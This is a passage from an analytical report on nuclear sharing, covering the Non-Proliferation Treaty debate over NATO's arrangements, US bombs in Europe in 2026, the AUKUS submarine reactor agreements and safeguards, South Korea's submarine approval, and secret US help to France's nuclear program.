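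The treaty's wording supports the claims about aircraft and planning, since it mentions neither. The claim about custody depends on what "control" means, and critics point out that Article I bans giving control even "indirectly". An ally that owns the aircraft, trains the pilot and guards the base arguably has some control.

During the treaty negotiations, American officials considered language that would have banned giving non-nuclear states "physical access" to nuclear weapons. Several senior officials thought it would be very hard to argue publicly that NATO's existing arrangements complied with such a ban. The final treaty bans the transfer of weapons and control but does not mention access. The peacetime arrangement therefore probably complies, especially now that coded locks prevent a German mechanic who handles an American bomb from setting it off.

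The claim that the treaty stops applying in war is the weakest part of the American case. No article suspends the treaty when fighting starts. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, which would be impractical in a nuclear war. Defenders can answer that the treaty exists to prevent nuclear war and has no purpose once one has begun. This is reasonable for a general war between NATO and the Soviet Union, but much less convincing for a limited war in which most of the treaty's members are at peace and still want it to apply. The exception also lets the governments that want to transfer weapons decide when the rule against doing so ends.

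Because the treaty's text did not clearly support their reading, the Americans relied partly on what other governments knew when they signed. An American briefing paper of March 1967, written before the Soviet Union signed, acknowledged that nobody could be certain how Moscow would interpret the treaty later. It added that the Soviets understood the American reading but could not be expected to approve of NATO's arrangements in public.

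The Soviet Union's silence about NATO nuclear sharing weakens Russia's current claim that sharing is illegal. The Soviet Union also had similar plans. Pacific Forum (2025), in a defense of NATO's position against a Chinese report, cites research on the Vistula program, which would have given Polish forces Soviet nuclear weapons in wartime. In December 2024 the president of Belarus said that dozens of Russian nuclear weapons were in his country. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, found no conclusive public evidence of warheads there as of January 2026. Even so, Russia gave up much of its standing to complain about NATO when it announced the policy of stationing weapons in Belarus. NATO governments that object to the Belarusian arrangement on legal grounds have a similar difficulty.

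The non-aligned states have a better case, because few of them took part in the private exchanges of 1967. They accepted a treaty whose text forbids transfers without mentioning a wartime exception, and at its review conferences they have called on nuclear-weapon states to give up sharing under any kind of security arrangement. They can fairly argue that an understanding between Washington, its allies and Moscow can't change what everybody else agreed to.

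Van Hooft reports that China and Russia also raise a practical objection, that several new nuclear-armed states would appear at once if the United States released its bombs in a war. Van Hooft calls their concerns obviously self-serving and replies that the hosts have no operational control in peacetime, and that needing permission from both the American president and European leaders makes the bombs less likely to be used. Both points are true, but neither addresses the objection, which is about what happens once the bombs are released.

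The treaty created no court to settle the matter. The American reading has prevailed in practice because the states that could have made an end to nuclear sharing a condition of the treaty chose not to.

### Bombs, bases and requests in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at six bases in five European countries. All are B61-12s, which have a yield of up to 50 kilotons, roughly three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The B61-12's guided tail makes it more accurate than the bombs it replaced, though the old Tornado jets still in service cannot use this feature. Another 80 to 100 bombs are in the United States as a reserve and for use outside Europe.

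| Country | American bombs | National aircraft for the nuclear role |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | F-16, with the F-35A to follow |
| Germany | Büchel | Tornado, with the F-35A to follow |
| Italy | Aviano and Ghedi | Tornado, with the F-35A to follow |
| Netherlands | Volkel | F-35A |
| Turkey | Incirlik, with 20 to 30 bombs | F-16, in a contingency only |
| Greece | None | A reserve squadron, in a contingency only |
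| Britain | Possibly Lakenheath | 12 F-35As on order or planned |

The total depends on whether the bombs have returned to Britain, which the United States left out of its deployments after 2008, so Kristensen and Korda give a range of 100 to 120 for January 2026. In the newsletter article *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, walberque argues that the United States moved an unknown number of B61-12s there between July 15 and 18, 2025, and let people watch the flights so that the allies would notice. The Federation of American Scientists doubts this in *Global Risk*, because the secure fence around the nuclear area was unfinished and enclosed about ten aircraft shelters instead of the planned 22. The flights looked like a nuclear shipment, but the United States would have had to relax its usual security standards to leave bombs at a half-built site, so the question remains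 open.

In June 2025 Britain decided to buy 12 F-35As for the sharing mission, which will operate from RAF Marham in Norfolk. Kristensen and Korda put the start of operations in the early 2030s, while Kristensen and colleagues put it in the middle of the decade. The Royal Air Force has had no nuclear role since 1998.

The decision will give Britain a smaller nuclear option alongside Trident, but one under American control. The prime minister can order a Trident launch alone, whereas a British pilot will be able to drop a B61-12 only if the American president has released it. The United States is not allowed to hand over a finished nuclear weapon, even to another nuclear power.

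Other allies have asked for a larger role since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington was open to placing nuclear weapons in more European countries, and that Poland and the Baltic states were interested. No agreement was imminent, according to *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026). Poland and Lithuania confirmed that talks were underway, but a Polish deputy defense minister denied any plan to host the weapons, according to *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (ABC News, 2026).

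Artur Kacprzyk, a Polish analyst quoted by ABC News, suggested a compromise called "nuclear sharing light". Polish aircraft would be certified to carry American bombs kept farther west, and could step in if German or Dutch jets were destroyed. Poland now appears to be moving toward this arrangement. UNN's *Польських пілотів навчатимуть керувати F-35, оснащеними ядерними бомбами* (2026), a Ukrainian article from November, reports that Poland has applied to join the program for nuclear-capable aircraft and would not store bombs. The claim comes from a NATO source quoted in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza and is not yet announced policy.

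In March, Finland's government said it would lift a long-standing legal ban on nuclear arms, which could allow American bombs on Finnish soil in wartime, according to a Reuters story in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). South Korean leaders have asked Washington to explore nuclear sharing and asked NATO members how their procedures work.

Allies seem to want the bombs mainly because they tie the United States to their defense, at a time when the Trump administration is reducing American conventional forces in Europe. The bombs' military value can't fully explain the demand, because a pilot would have to fly through Russian air defenses to drop one. Van Hooft questions how many pilots would get through, though the stealthy F-35A should improve their chances.

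### Did sharing keep allies from building their own bombs?

van Hooft makes the strongest claim for the policy. In the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or began nuclear weapons programs, and none of them has a bomb today. In van Hooft's account American guarantees, including nuclear sharing, were crucial in dissuading allies, and they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

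The list is better evidence for the value of guarantees than for the value of sharing. Norway, Japan and Australia gave up the idea without taking American bombs for their own aircraft. South Korea explored building its own bomb in the 1970s, while it had American nuclear weapons on its territory, where they remained until 1991. Those weapons were for American forces, so South Korea neither provided aircraft to deliver them nor joined in nuclear planning as a NATO host would. Its case still shows that an ally can host foreign nuclear weapons and want one that it controls.

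West Germany is the most important case because it had the industry to build a bomb, faced the largest Soviet army in Europe and had more reason than most to doubt that an American president would risk New York to defend Hamburg. It received American weapons for its forces, joined the Nuclear Planning Group and then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. This sequence is consistent with the claim that nuclear sharing discouraged allies from building their own weapons.

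Other factors also worked against a West German bomb, however. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1957 and 1958 it secretly discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after he returned to power. The Soviet Union might have treated a German bomb as a reason for war. Hundreds of thousands of American troops in the country were a more convincing guarantee than any bomb, and Washington could threaten to withdraw them. Van Hooft cites a study by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy whose title credits the United States with having "thwarted" West Germany's nuclear ambitions through coercion.

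Sharing probably made it easier for allies to accept not having nuclear weapons of their own. A West German chancellor could tell voters that their country had a part in NATO's nuclear defense and was not merely the place where others would fight. The failure of the Multilateral Force helps show how much sharing was needed. Bonn wanted joint ownership, did not get it, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. A role in planning and delivery was enough, at least when combined with American troops and American pressure. It would be a mistake to expect the same result from the bombs alone, which are roughly all that some allies would have left if the troops went home.

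## Sealed reactors for a state without nuclear weapons: AUKUS

Australia will own its nuclear-powered submarines outright, including the reactors and the weapons-grade uranium inside them, whereas NATO's host countries never own the American bombs at their bases. But this is a sealed transfer, so Australia may operate the reactors but not open, copy or refuel them.

AUKUS is to provide Australia with up to eight submarines, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*. The United States plans to sell it three to five Virginia-class boats, starting in the early 2030s. Australia will build the others to a British-led design called SSN-AUKUS, using British reactors. The first Australian-built boat is due in the early 2040s. None of the submarines will carry nuclear weapons.

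No country has sold a naval reactor to a state without nuclear weapons before. The nearest precedent is probably India's lease of a Soviet nuclear submarine in 1988, when India had tested a nuclear device but had no declared arsenal. India returned the submarine three years later.

### From information to reactors

The three governments signed the first AUKUS agreement in Canberra in November 2021, and it covered only the sharing of information. Australia could hardly decide whether to buy a reactor without knowing how many technicians it would need or how a dockyard would maintain it, and American and British law kept such details secret. After about 18 months of planning, the three leaders announced in March 2023 how Australia would get its submarines.

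Selling the reactors required a second agreement, which the three governments signed in August 2024. The text is in the Australian Submarine Agency's *Agreement among the Government of Australia, the Government of the United Kingdom*.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| In force | February 8, 2022, until the second agreement replaced it | January 17, 2025, to the end of 2075 |
| Information on naval reactors | Yes | Yes |
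| Reactors, parts and other equipment | No | Yes, by sale from the United States or Britain |
| Nuclear fuel | No | Yes, but only inside complete, welded power units |

The 2024 agreement makes the sales lawful without committing anyone to a particular sale. The governments still have to settle prices, dates and numbers in separate contracts. *Report 224* (2024), by the Parliament of Australia's treaties committee, supported the agreement but recommended that Parliament also scrutinize these contracts.

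### What Australia may do with the reactors

Under Article I, the United States and Britain may supply Australia only if they determine that doing so "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to their own defense and security. The 1958 agreement with Britain has the same condition, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act. Each supplier applies the test for itself, so a future American president could stop deliveries without breaking the agreement. Under a separate memorandum, the suppliers should not withhold anything unreasonably, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*. Australia could object if they did, but it would have no remedy, because the three governments must settle disagreements by consultation, without a court or arbitrator.

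The chain reaction in each submarine takes place inside a welded power unit. Australia will connect this unit to pumps, turbines and electrical systems without ever handling the fuel, and it may not alter the material inside "in form or content" unless both suppliers agree in writing. An annex limits the total amount of uranium to what the planned submarines need. The same annex lists equipment for "refueling" among the things Australia may receive, which is odd because modern cores are designed to last as long as the boat. This may just be standard wording.

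**Enrichment and reprocessing.** Australia may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for naval propulsion, make reactor fuel, or use fuel from anyone but the suppliers. In the long run these bans probably matter more than the welds that seal the reactors. The agreement allows the suppliers to share information on designing and manufacturing naval reactors, so Australian engineers might eventually learn a good deal about them. But if Australia built its own reactor, it would have no permitted source of fuel. The suppliers also may not share important information about enrichment or reprocessing technology with Australia.

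Australia also has little say over the price of the fuel. It pays the market price for comparable uranium where one exists, but weapons-grade uranium has no commercial market, so the United States and Britain set the price together.

Australia must protect the secrecy of what it receives at least as well as the supplier does. Each person needs separate approval to see reactor information, in addition to an ordinary security clearance. Any computer system that handles this information must meet the requirements of the US naval reactor program, even if it is in an Australian office and holds British documents.

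None of the three AUKUS countries may pass the technology to another country, or to a person who isn't a citizen of one of the three, unless they agree in writing. The restrictions also cover improvements. If an Australian company invents something based on American reactor technology, Australia must ensure that the United States owns the invention, though Australia keeps a free license to use it for government purposes. If Britain passes on something it received under the 1958 agreement, the United States still counts as the supplier, so it will keep some control over the British reactors too, to the extent that they contain American technology.

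Australia must cover the United States' and Britain's losses if the nuclear material causes harm, even if the cause is a mistake in the reactor's design or manufacture. For a secondhand American submarine, this indemnity begins only when Australia takes over the boat. The suppliers also give no warranty that their equipment is suitable for any particular use. Australia must also deal with its own spent fuel, whereas the 1958 agreement allowed Britain to send its spent fuel back to the United States.

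**Ending the agreement.** Any of the three countries can leave the agreement with a year's notice. Only the other two then gain the right to demand the return or destruction of what they supplied. If the United States withdrew, it could therefore refuse further help but would not gain a right to take back submarines it had already sold. The suppliers also have a separate right of return, required by US law, if Australia seriously breaches its non-proliferation commitments. Australia's duties on secrecy, waste and indemnity continue after the agreement ends.

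These terms are much stricter than those Britain received in 1958, which allowed Britain to start its own reactor industry. Australia gets more submarines but will still depend on its suppliers for every future reactor.

### Half a tonne of uranium that inspectors can't measure

Neither supplier publishes how much uranium its submarine reactors contain. Independent estimates are about half a tonne for a Virginia-class boat. At 95 percent enrichment, that would include about 475 kilograms of U-235. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of U-235, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. One submarine would therefore hold about 19 significant quantities, and eight would hold about 150 if the British reactors contain a similar amount.

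At an ordinary nuclear plant, the state declares its material, and inspectors check the declaration by counting fuel assemblies, measuring samples, sealing containers and leaving cameras running. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month if it is fresh, or within three months if it has been in a reactor.

This doesn't work on a submarine. The boat may be at sea for months in a location its navy keeps secret. Inspectors can't measure the fuel without cutting open the reactor, and the fuel's design is classified. The AUKUS agreement also requires the three governments to protect naval reactor information from the IAEA.

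Australia is negotiating under Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which lets a state remove nuclear material from ordinary safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons, agree with the IAEA on when safeguards will stop and resume, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

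No state had completed an Article 14 arrangement when AUKUS began. Canada might have been the first, but its plan to buy nuclear submarines failed in the 1980s. Brazil, which is building a nuclear submarine and can enrich its own uranium, has been negotiating similar terms.

The three AUKUS governments say that inspectors will have a role throughout the life of Australia's submarines. The details are still being negotiated, but the obvious method is to treat each power unit as a single sealed object. Inspectors could confirm the unit's identity when it arrives, put seals wherever someone would have to cut to reach the fuel, and check the seals whenever the submarine is in port. They would have a good chance of finding out if anyone had opened the unit, though they would not know exactly what was inside it.

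Australia, the United States and Britain must all agree that the arrangement protects their secrets, does not unduly interfere with the submarines and meets "the highest nonproliferation standard" before Australia can conclude it. No nuclear material may go to Australia until then. In July 2026 the former Australian senator Rex Patrick argued that the government had still not solved the proliferation problem, and that this could bring the whole program to "a dead stop" (Patrick (2026), in *AUKUS Inquiry exposes nuclear weapon-sized crater*). This is possible under the agreement's terms, but the first submarine is not due until about 2032, so the negotiators still have several years.

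Most arms control experts who criticize AUKUS worry about the precedent it sets and do not expect Australia itself to build a bomb. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has argued since 2021 that another state could enrich uranium, announce that it was for submarines, take it out of safeguards and then make weapons with it. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors. Critics also point out that the United States could have avoided part of the problem by using low-enriched uranium, as France does in its submarines.

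The three governments reply that their terms set a high standard for any later arrangement of this kind. A welded reactor unit is extremely hard to open, opening it would disable the submarine, and Australia lacks the chemical plants to turn the fuel into weapons material.

China goes further than Western critics, arguing that transferring tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state violates the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that all IAEA members should decide how to handle such a transfer. The treaty does not ban naval reactors, and China has an obvious interest in stopping submarines that might operate against its navy. But China is right that Australia and the IAEA are setting terms that will affect everyone else.

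The governments can defend the arrangement with Australia more convincingly than the precedent it sets. AUKUS is relatively safe because Australia neither enriches uranium nor handles the fuel, but Article 14 doesn't require either restriction. A state with its own enrichment plant could cite AUKUS as proof that submarine fuel can leave ordinary safeguards, while refusing the limits that made AUKUS acceptable. The IAEA's board could insist on equivalent limits, but it would have to do so in each case.

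### What an American president must certify

American law normally requires an act of Congress before the Navy can sell a warship that weighs more than 3,000 tons or is less than 20 years old. In December 2023 Congress authorized the sale of up to three Virginia-class submarines to Australia, two of them from the Navy's existing fleet. Australia hopes to buy up to five, so Congress may have to pass another law.

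At least 270 days before a submarine changes hands, the president must certify to Congress that:

- the sale will not degrade American undersea capabilities, is consistent with US foreign policy and national security interests, and furthers the AUKUS partnership
- the United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines to meet its own needs as well as Australia's
- Australia has paid its share of the extra capacity and is able to host and fully operate the boats.

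The condition about American capabilities is the hardest to meet. In 2025 US shipyards were building about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year. The Navy wanted two a year for itself, or a total of about 2.33 a year to make up for the boats going to Australia as well. If production does not improve, any sale will leave the Navy with fewer submarines than it planned. A president could still argue that Australian crews would use the submarines for the same purposes, but that would come close to promising that Australia would join an American war. Australia's government says it has made no such promise.

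The first submarine is due around 2032, so the president who signs the certification will probably be the one elected in 2028. The Congressional Research Service has described an alternative in which the United States would keep the boats and operate them from Australia, letting Australia spend its money on other forces. Australia would be protected by American submarines without owning any, much as some NATO countries host American nuclear bombs that they don't own.

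Australia has promised US$3 billion to expand the American submarine industry and paid the first US$500 million in February 2025. The public inquiry into AUKUS, a critical investigation that Australian campaigners organized in 2026, says on its website that the country has already spent A$10 billion on American and British shipyards (AUKUS Public Inquiry (2026)). That is close to the total Australia has promised the two countries' industries, so the figure may include commitments as well as payments.

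In June 2025 the Pentagon began reviewing the whole deal. Elbridge Colby, who led the review, had previously questioned whether the United States could spare the submarines. President Trump publicly endorsed AUKUS when he met Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, that October, before the Pentagon finished the review in December, although the Guardian's *Aukus is ‘worst, riskiest and most costly’ Australian defence decision ever* describes him as agreeing to support it after the review. The Pentagon said it had found ways to strengthen the partnership but did not publish the review. Trump's endorsement and the Pentagon's statement are good evidence that the administration wants the deal to continue, but they give outsiders little evidence about whether the shipyards can deliver the submarines.

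### AUKUS in late 2026

On October 26, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth named USS *Colorado* as the first submarine of the rotational force at HMAS Stirling (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). It will be the first American nuclear submarine to deploy to Australia under AUKUS, according to The Queenslander's *First AUKUS nuclear sub to come to Australia revealed* (2026). A month later, Australia received its first Virginia-class training systems at the same base (Singsit, 2026, *Australia receives first Virginia-class submarine simulators at Stirling*). Both steps help Australia prepare without requiring the United States to give up a submarine.

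A House of Commons committee warned in April 2026 that "political drift" could derail AUKUS and that progress in some areas had already fallen short, according to Janes. Delays in Britain matter to Australia because it is relying on British reactors for the submarines it plans to build. The two countries signed a fifty-year treaty in 2025 to support this work. The Australian Greens' *Dissenting Report* opposed the treaty and called for Parliament to examine all of AUKUS.

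The most critical assessment came on November 4, 2026, when the public inquiry released its report, *Surrendering Australia: the Aukus Deception*. Peter Garrett, a former Labor minister, led the inquiry with four other commissioners, including Chris Barrie, a former head of the Australian armed forces. They received more than 1,000 submissions and held ten days of hearings. The report called AUKUS the "worst, riskiest and most costly" defense decision by any Australian government and made 16 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov't to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026). The main one was to terminate the submarine plan immediately. Albanese had said the day before that work on AUKUS was progressing very well.

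The commissioners doubted that the submarines would arrive on schedule. They also argued that AUKUS would tie Australia to American war plans and make a war with China more likely. The Point's *'Worst, most costly and riskiest defence decision'* (2026) reports that Garrett put the cost at about half a trillion Australian dollars, adding A$180 billion for radioactive waste to the usual estimate of A$368 billion.

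Garrett also said that there were "no refunds, no enforceable obligations on partner countries" and no recourse if things went wrong. The 2024 agreement largely supports Garrett on enforcement. The suppliers decide for themselves whether a transfer is too risky and give no warranty, and Australia can't take them to court. The agreement contains no promise to return Australia's payments if the United States decides against a sale.

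However, the inquiry was not neutral. Supporters funded it, and the Australian Peace and Security Forum coordinated it. The commissioners included an ambassador for a campaign against nuclear weapons and a co-head of the Australia Institute, the think tank that publishes The Point. When Garrett launched the inquiry in June, he already called AUKUS the most costly decision that an Australian government had made in secret, as quoted in Radio Free's *Investigating the foolish* (2026). The inquiry's website wrongly claimed that Parliament had given the deal "zero" scrutiny. The treaties committee held four public hearings on the 2024 agreement and received 260 submissions. But the government had not consulted the public before sending the agreement to the committee, and it refused to hold a broader public review.

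Supporters of AUKUS also objected to the inquiry's strategic reasoning. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS inquiry scepticism runs only one way* faulted the commissioners for questioning American motives at length but China's barely at all. Jennifer Parker of UNSW Canberra agreed with some recommendations, such as writing a national security strategy, but found others tangential or even concerning (*Australia needs serious discussion on AUKUS. This inquiry didn’t deliver it*, 2026).

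Gareth Evans, a former foreign minister, raised similar doubts, telling the inquiry that the submarines might never arrive, would cost too much and would reduce Australia's freedom to decide for itself (Evans (2026), in *The case against the AUKUS submarine project*). The concern about delivery is the easiest to test, because the certification will be hard to justify if American production is still well below two boats a year by 2030. The argument about sovereignty depends more on what Australia would do in a crisis. Australian officers will command the submarines, so the United States won't be able to order them into battle. But it could still refuse to maintain them, and an Australian government that had spent so much on them would find that hard to ignore.

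### Arms exports without a license

Besides the submarines, AUKUS includes joint work on other military technology, such as undersea drones and hypersonic missiles, known as pillar two. Engineers on these projects complained that they needed an American export license for almost every exchange. Congress therefore told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most arms export licensing if their own controls were strong enough.

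The exemption took effect on September 1, 2024. Approved companies and government bodies in the three countries can now send each other most military goods, technical data and services without asking for a license each time. The recipient still needs permission to pass anything on to a fourth country. Australia expected the exemption to cover more than 70 percent of the American defense exports to Australia that had previously needed a State Department license.

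In return, Australia made it an offense in 2024 to share controlled military technology with some foreign nationals inside Australia without a permit. A laboratory in Melbourne may therefore find it easier to work with a company in Texas but harder to work with a visiting researcher from Asia.

The State Department also published a list of excluded technologies, which still need a license. It includes:

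- many long-range missiles and their parts
- features that stop a buyer from taking equipment apart to learn how it works
- some software source code and manufacturing know-how.

Separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act and the 2024 agreement govern the reactors, so the exemption did little to ease the sharing of the submarines' most sensitive technology.

The exemption probably saves time more than it widens access, because the United States already approved nearly all license applications for defense trade with Britain. The excluded list still covers knowledge that would let an ally modify or copy a weapon, including some of what Britain wanted for the F-35. It also overlaps with pillar two, since hypersonic missiles can fall under the missile restrictions. Australia and Britain can now get American equipment more easily, but the United States still decides case by case whether to share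 much of the knowledge behind it.

### South Korea and the "one-off"

When AUKUS began, a senior American official told reporters that sharing naval reactors with Australia was a "one-off" and that the official did not expect the United States to do it for anyone else. South Korea had reportedly asked for submarine fuel the year before, and the first Trump administration had refused.

Trump reversed this position in his second term. In October 2025 Lee Jae-myung, the South Korean president, asked him for fuel so that South Korea could build submarines that could track North Korean and Chinese boats for longer. Trump announced his approval the next day. He said South Korea would build the submarine in Philadelphia, where the South Korean company Hanwha owns a shipyard, but Seoul wants to build it at home. In a joint fact sheet that November, the United States confirmed that it had "given approval"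 for nuclear-powered attack submarines and would work with South Korea on ways to obtain fuel. The fact sheet also covered South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States.

| | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| American decision | An agreement in force and a law authorizing sales | A presidential announcement and a joint fact sheet |
| Reactor | American or British, in a welded unit | South Korean design |
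| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium that Australia never handles | Uranium below 20 percent enrichment, according to South Korean plans |
| Nuclear industry | One research reactor and no power stations | More than 20 power reactors and a large export industry |

South Korea can't use fuel from its nuclear power program in submarines because its 2015 civil nuclear agreement with the United States limits American material and technology to peaceful purposes. It would need a separate military agreement, and the 1958 amendments to the Atomic Energy Act did not reserve these for particular allies. US officials could promise that AUKUS was a one-off, but their successors were free to change the policy.

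Low-enriched fuel would reduce one danger, because South Korea would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb. Other features of the plan are more worrying than AUKUS. South Korea would probably handle the submarine fuel itself, and it also wants to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for its power stations. The joint fact sheet supported a process that could lead to both. South Korea once explored building a nuclear weapon, and in recent polls about 70 percent or more of its people have said they want one. Australia gave up little by promising not to enrich or reprocess for its submarines, because it had no such plants, but South Korea would give up much more by making the same promises.

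The approval has already influenced Japan. In November 2025 its defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, cited the Australian and South Korean plans when he argued that Japan should consider nuclear-powered submarines too.

An American president has now approved nuclear submarines for South Korea, another ally without nuclear weapons, so AUKUS is no longer a political exception. But Australia is still the only such ally with an agreement that allows it to receive a reactor or its fuel. If the United States supplies South Korea with fuel without demanding limits on enrichment and reprocessing, it will be harder to argue that AUKUS set a high standard for later cases.

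## Close allies refused or helped in part: France and Canada

France and Canada were also close American allies when they sought nuclear technology, but neither received what Britain or Australia did. Their cases help test explanations of why the United States shares this technology. For example, Britain and France were both NATO allies facing the Soviet Union, so that alone can't explain why only Britain got warhead designs.

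The United States withheld its nuclear weapon designs from France in 1958 but sold it submarine fuel in 1959. It opposed France's nuclear arsenal in the 1960s, then secretly helped France with it in the 1970s. An American president approved Canada's plan for nuclear submarines, but Canada then abandoned it.

### Why France did not qualify in 1958

On July 5, 1958, two days after the United States signed its agreement with Britain, John Foster Dulles met Charles de Gaulle, who had just returned to power. According to the U.S. Department of State, Dulles said that French forces could train to use American nuclear weapons under NATO plans and that the United States intended to help with nuclear propulsion for French submarines. De Gaulle told him that France would explode its own device "within some months". He had little interest in American weapons on French soil if an American or NATO's commander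 would give the order to use them.

Dulles offered no weapon designs. France had not yet tested a weapon, so it could not meet the new law's requirement of substantial progress. In July 1959 Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's secretary general, wrote that the United States was ready to treat France as it treated Britain. The State Department called this "entirely incorrect" and wanted to correct Spaak promptly, before he gave de Gaulle false ideas about American policy.

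### Fuel without a reactor

That test did not apply to submarine reactors, so France could legally have received one. The main difficulty was security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959). By March 1959 the French had agreed to run the project through their armed forces, which the Americans had cleared, instead of their atomic energy commission. White House officials thought the project could go ahead within two weeks.

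It still faced opposition in Washington. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval reactor program, considered the submarine the country's "last major secret". His stand encouraged Senator Clinton Anderson, who had already complained about sharing reactor data with Britain. De Gaulle was also withdrawing France's Mediterranean fleet from the forces it had promised NATO in wartime, which gave Anderson another argument, though it created no legal bar.

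On May 7, 1959, the two governments signed a smaller deal. According to the State Department, the United States would sell France enriched uranium over ten years for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. France received the fuel but had to develop the reactor itself. The first French nuclear submarine, *Le Redoutable*, entered service in 1971, eight years after Britain's *Dreadnought*. The refusal probably delayed France, but France ended up with a reactor industry that the United States did not control.

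| | Britain in 1958 | France in 1958–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | NATO member | NATO member |
| Aim | A nuclear force under its own command | A nuclear force under its own command |
| Nuclear tests | Fission bombs since 1952, a successful hydrogen bomb in 1957 | None |
| Technical return | Weapon designs and test data | Little to offer on weapons |
| American weapons on its soil | Agreed to host Thor missiles | Refused any that France did not control |
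| Security | Fuchs and Maclean had spied for Moscow | American officials distrusted its atomic energy commission |

France differed from Britain most clearly in its later start and in the terms it set for hosting weapons. Because of those terms, NATO's commander moved nine nuclear strike squadrons from France to Britain and West Germany, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Council Report*. Britain received American help even though it also wanted an independent bomb and no known French leak matched what Fuchs had given the Soviets from within the British program.

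### Opposition in the 1960s

The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960) describes a French offer to participate fully in NATO in return for Polaris missiles. Washington did not accept, and in 1961 it agreed to share information with France only at the lowest level set out in the law, as it had with several other NATO allies.

After the Nassau meeting in December 1962, Kennedy offered France Polaris on terms similar to Britain's. De Gaulle turned it down the following month, pointing out that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them. Britain already had a thermonuclear warhead and was about to commission a nuclear submarine. The offer was therefore worth much more to Britain, partly because of the help it had received since 1958.

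President Johnson then made opposition to the French force formal policy. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred agencies from assisting France with warheads or strategic delivery systems. It ruled out any exchange or sale that would significantly affect their "timing, quality or costs", or that would identify the United States as a major supplier. The policy exempted forces that an ally assigned to NATO on nearly the same terms Britain had accepted at Nassau.

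Under the ban, American officials also refused to let companies export advanced computers to France for weapon design. In 1966 France left NATO's integrated military command, and the United States suspended the 1961 agreement. Despite these restrictions, France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

### Negative guidance

De Gaulle resigned in 1969, and that December the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with missiles. President Nixon was sympathetic. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais writes that Nixon thought Washington could not stop the French program, so it might as well take a stake in it. Nixon reasoned that this would strengthen the Western deterrent against the Soviet Union and give the Americans a better view of French forces.

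The help began in the early 1970s and covered only missiles France already had. American experts advised on bonding propellant to the missile casing, on corroding gas tanks and on gyroscopes. Gyroscope drift could force a submarine to surface and check its position by the stars. In June 1973 Nixon offered Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, more help and said it carried no "political price".

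The French also wanted to discuss warheads. William Hyland, a member of Nixon's National Security Council staff, warned that meeting their requests could take the United States beyond its cooperation with Britain. Sharing designs would also have required a new agreement that Congress could examine. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained a way around this to Robert Galley, the French armed forces minister, at a secret meeting in California on August 31, 1973. Where the Americans could not supply information, they could criticize French work. "We can say 'That's the wrong way,'" he told Galley, according to the U.S. Department of State. He compared it to a seminar in which the French would present three possibilities and the Americans would say what was wrong with each.

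American officials called this negative guidance. It can reveal nearly as much as a direct answer. If a laboratory has three candidate designs and an expert rejects two, the laboratory knows which one to pursue without seeing a drawing. The expert's judgment draws on years of tests that the laboratory would otherwise have to carry out itself.

*Memorandum from Helmut Sonnenfeldt to Henry A. Kissinger, 'Nuclear Cooperation with France'* (1973) describes a program covering six areas, including decoys, multiple warheads and underground testing. The first session on warheads, planned for mid-October, would help the French choose a "trigger", the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb. The Americans could share nothing classified above Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy, except intelligence on Soviet missile defenses, which they handled separately. Sonnenfeldt noted that the program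 would make France somewhat dependent on the United States and let Washington control the pace.

Both sides took care to hide the source of the advice. Galley said only two or three French officials would be in contact with the Americans about warheads. The advice would be presented to French engineers as conclusions drawn from French tests.

### What the records confirm

The public learned of the program in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, described it in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, drawing on interviews with former officials. In 2011 William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group, published more than 50 declassified documents on it. They confirm that American officials planned to use negative guidance, and they show that American help began in 1970–71 rather than 1973.

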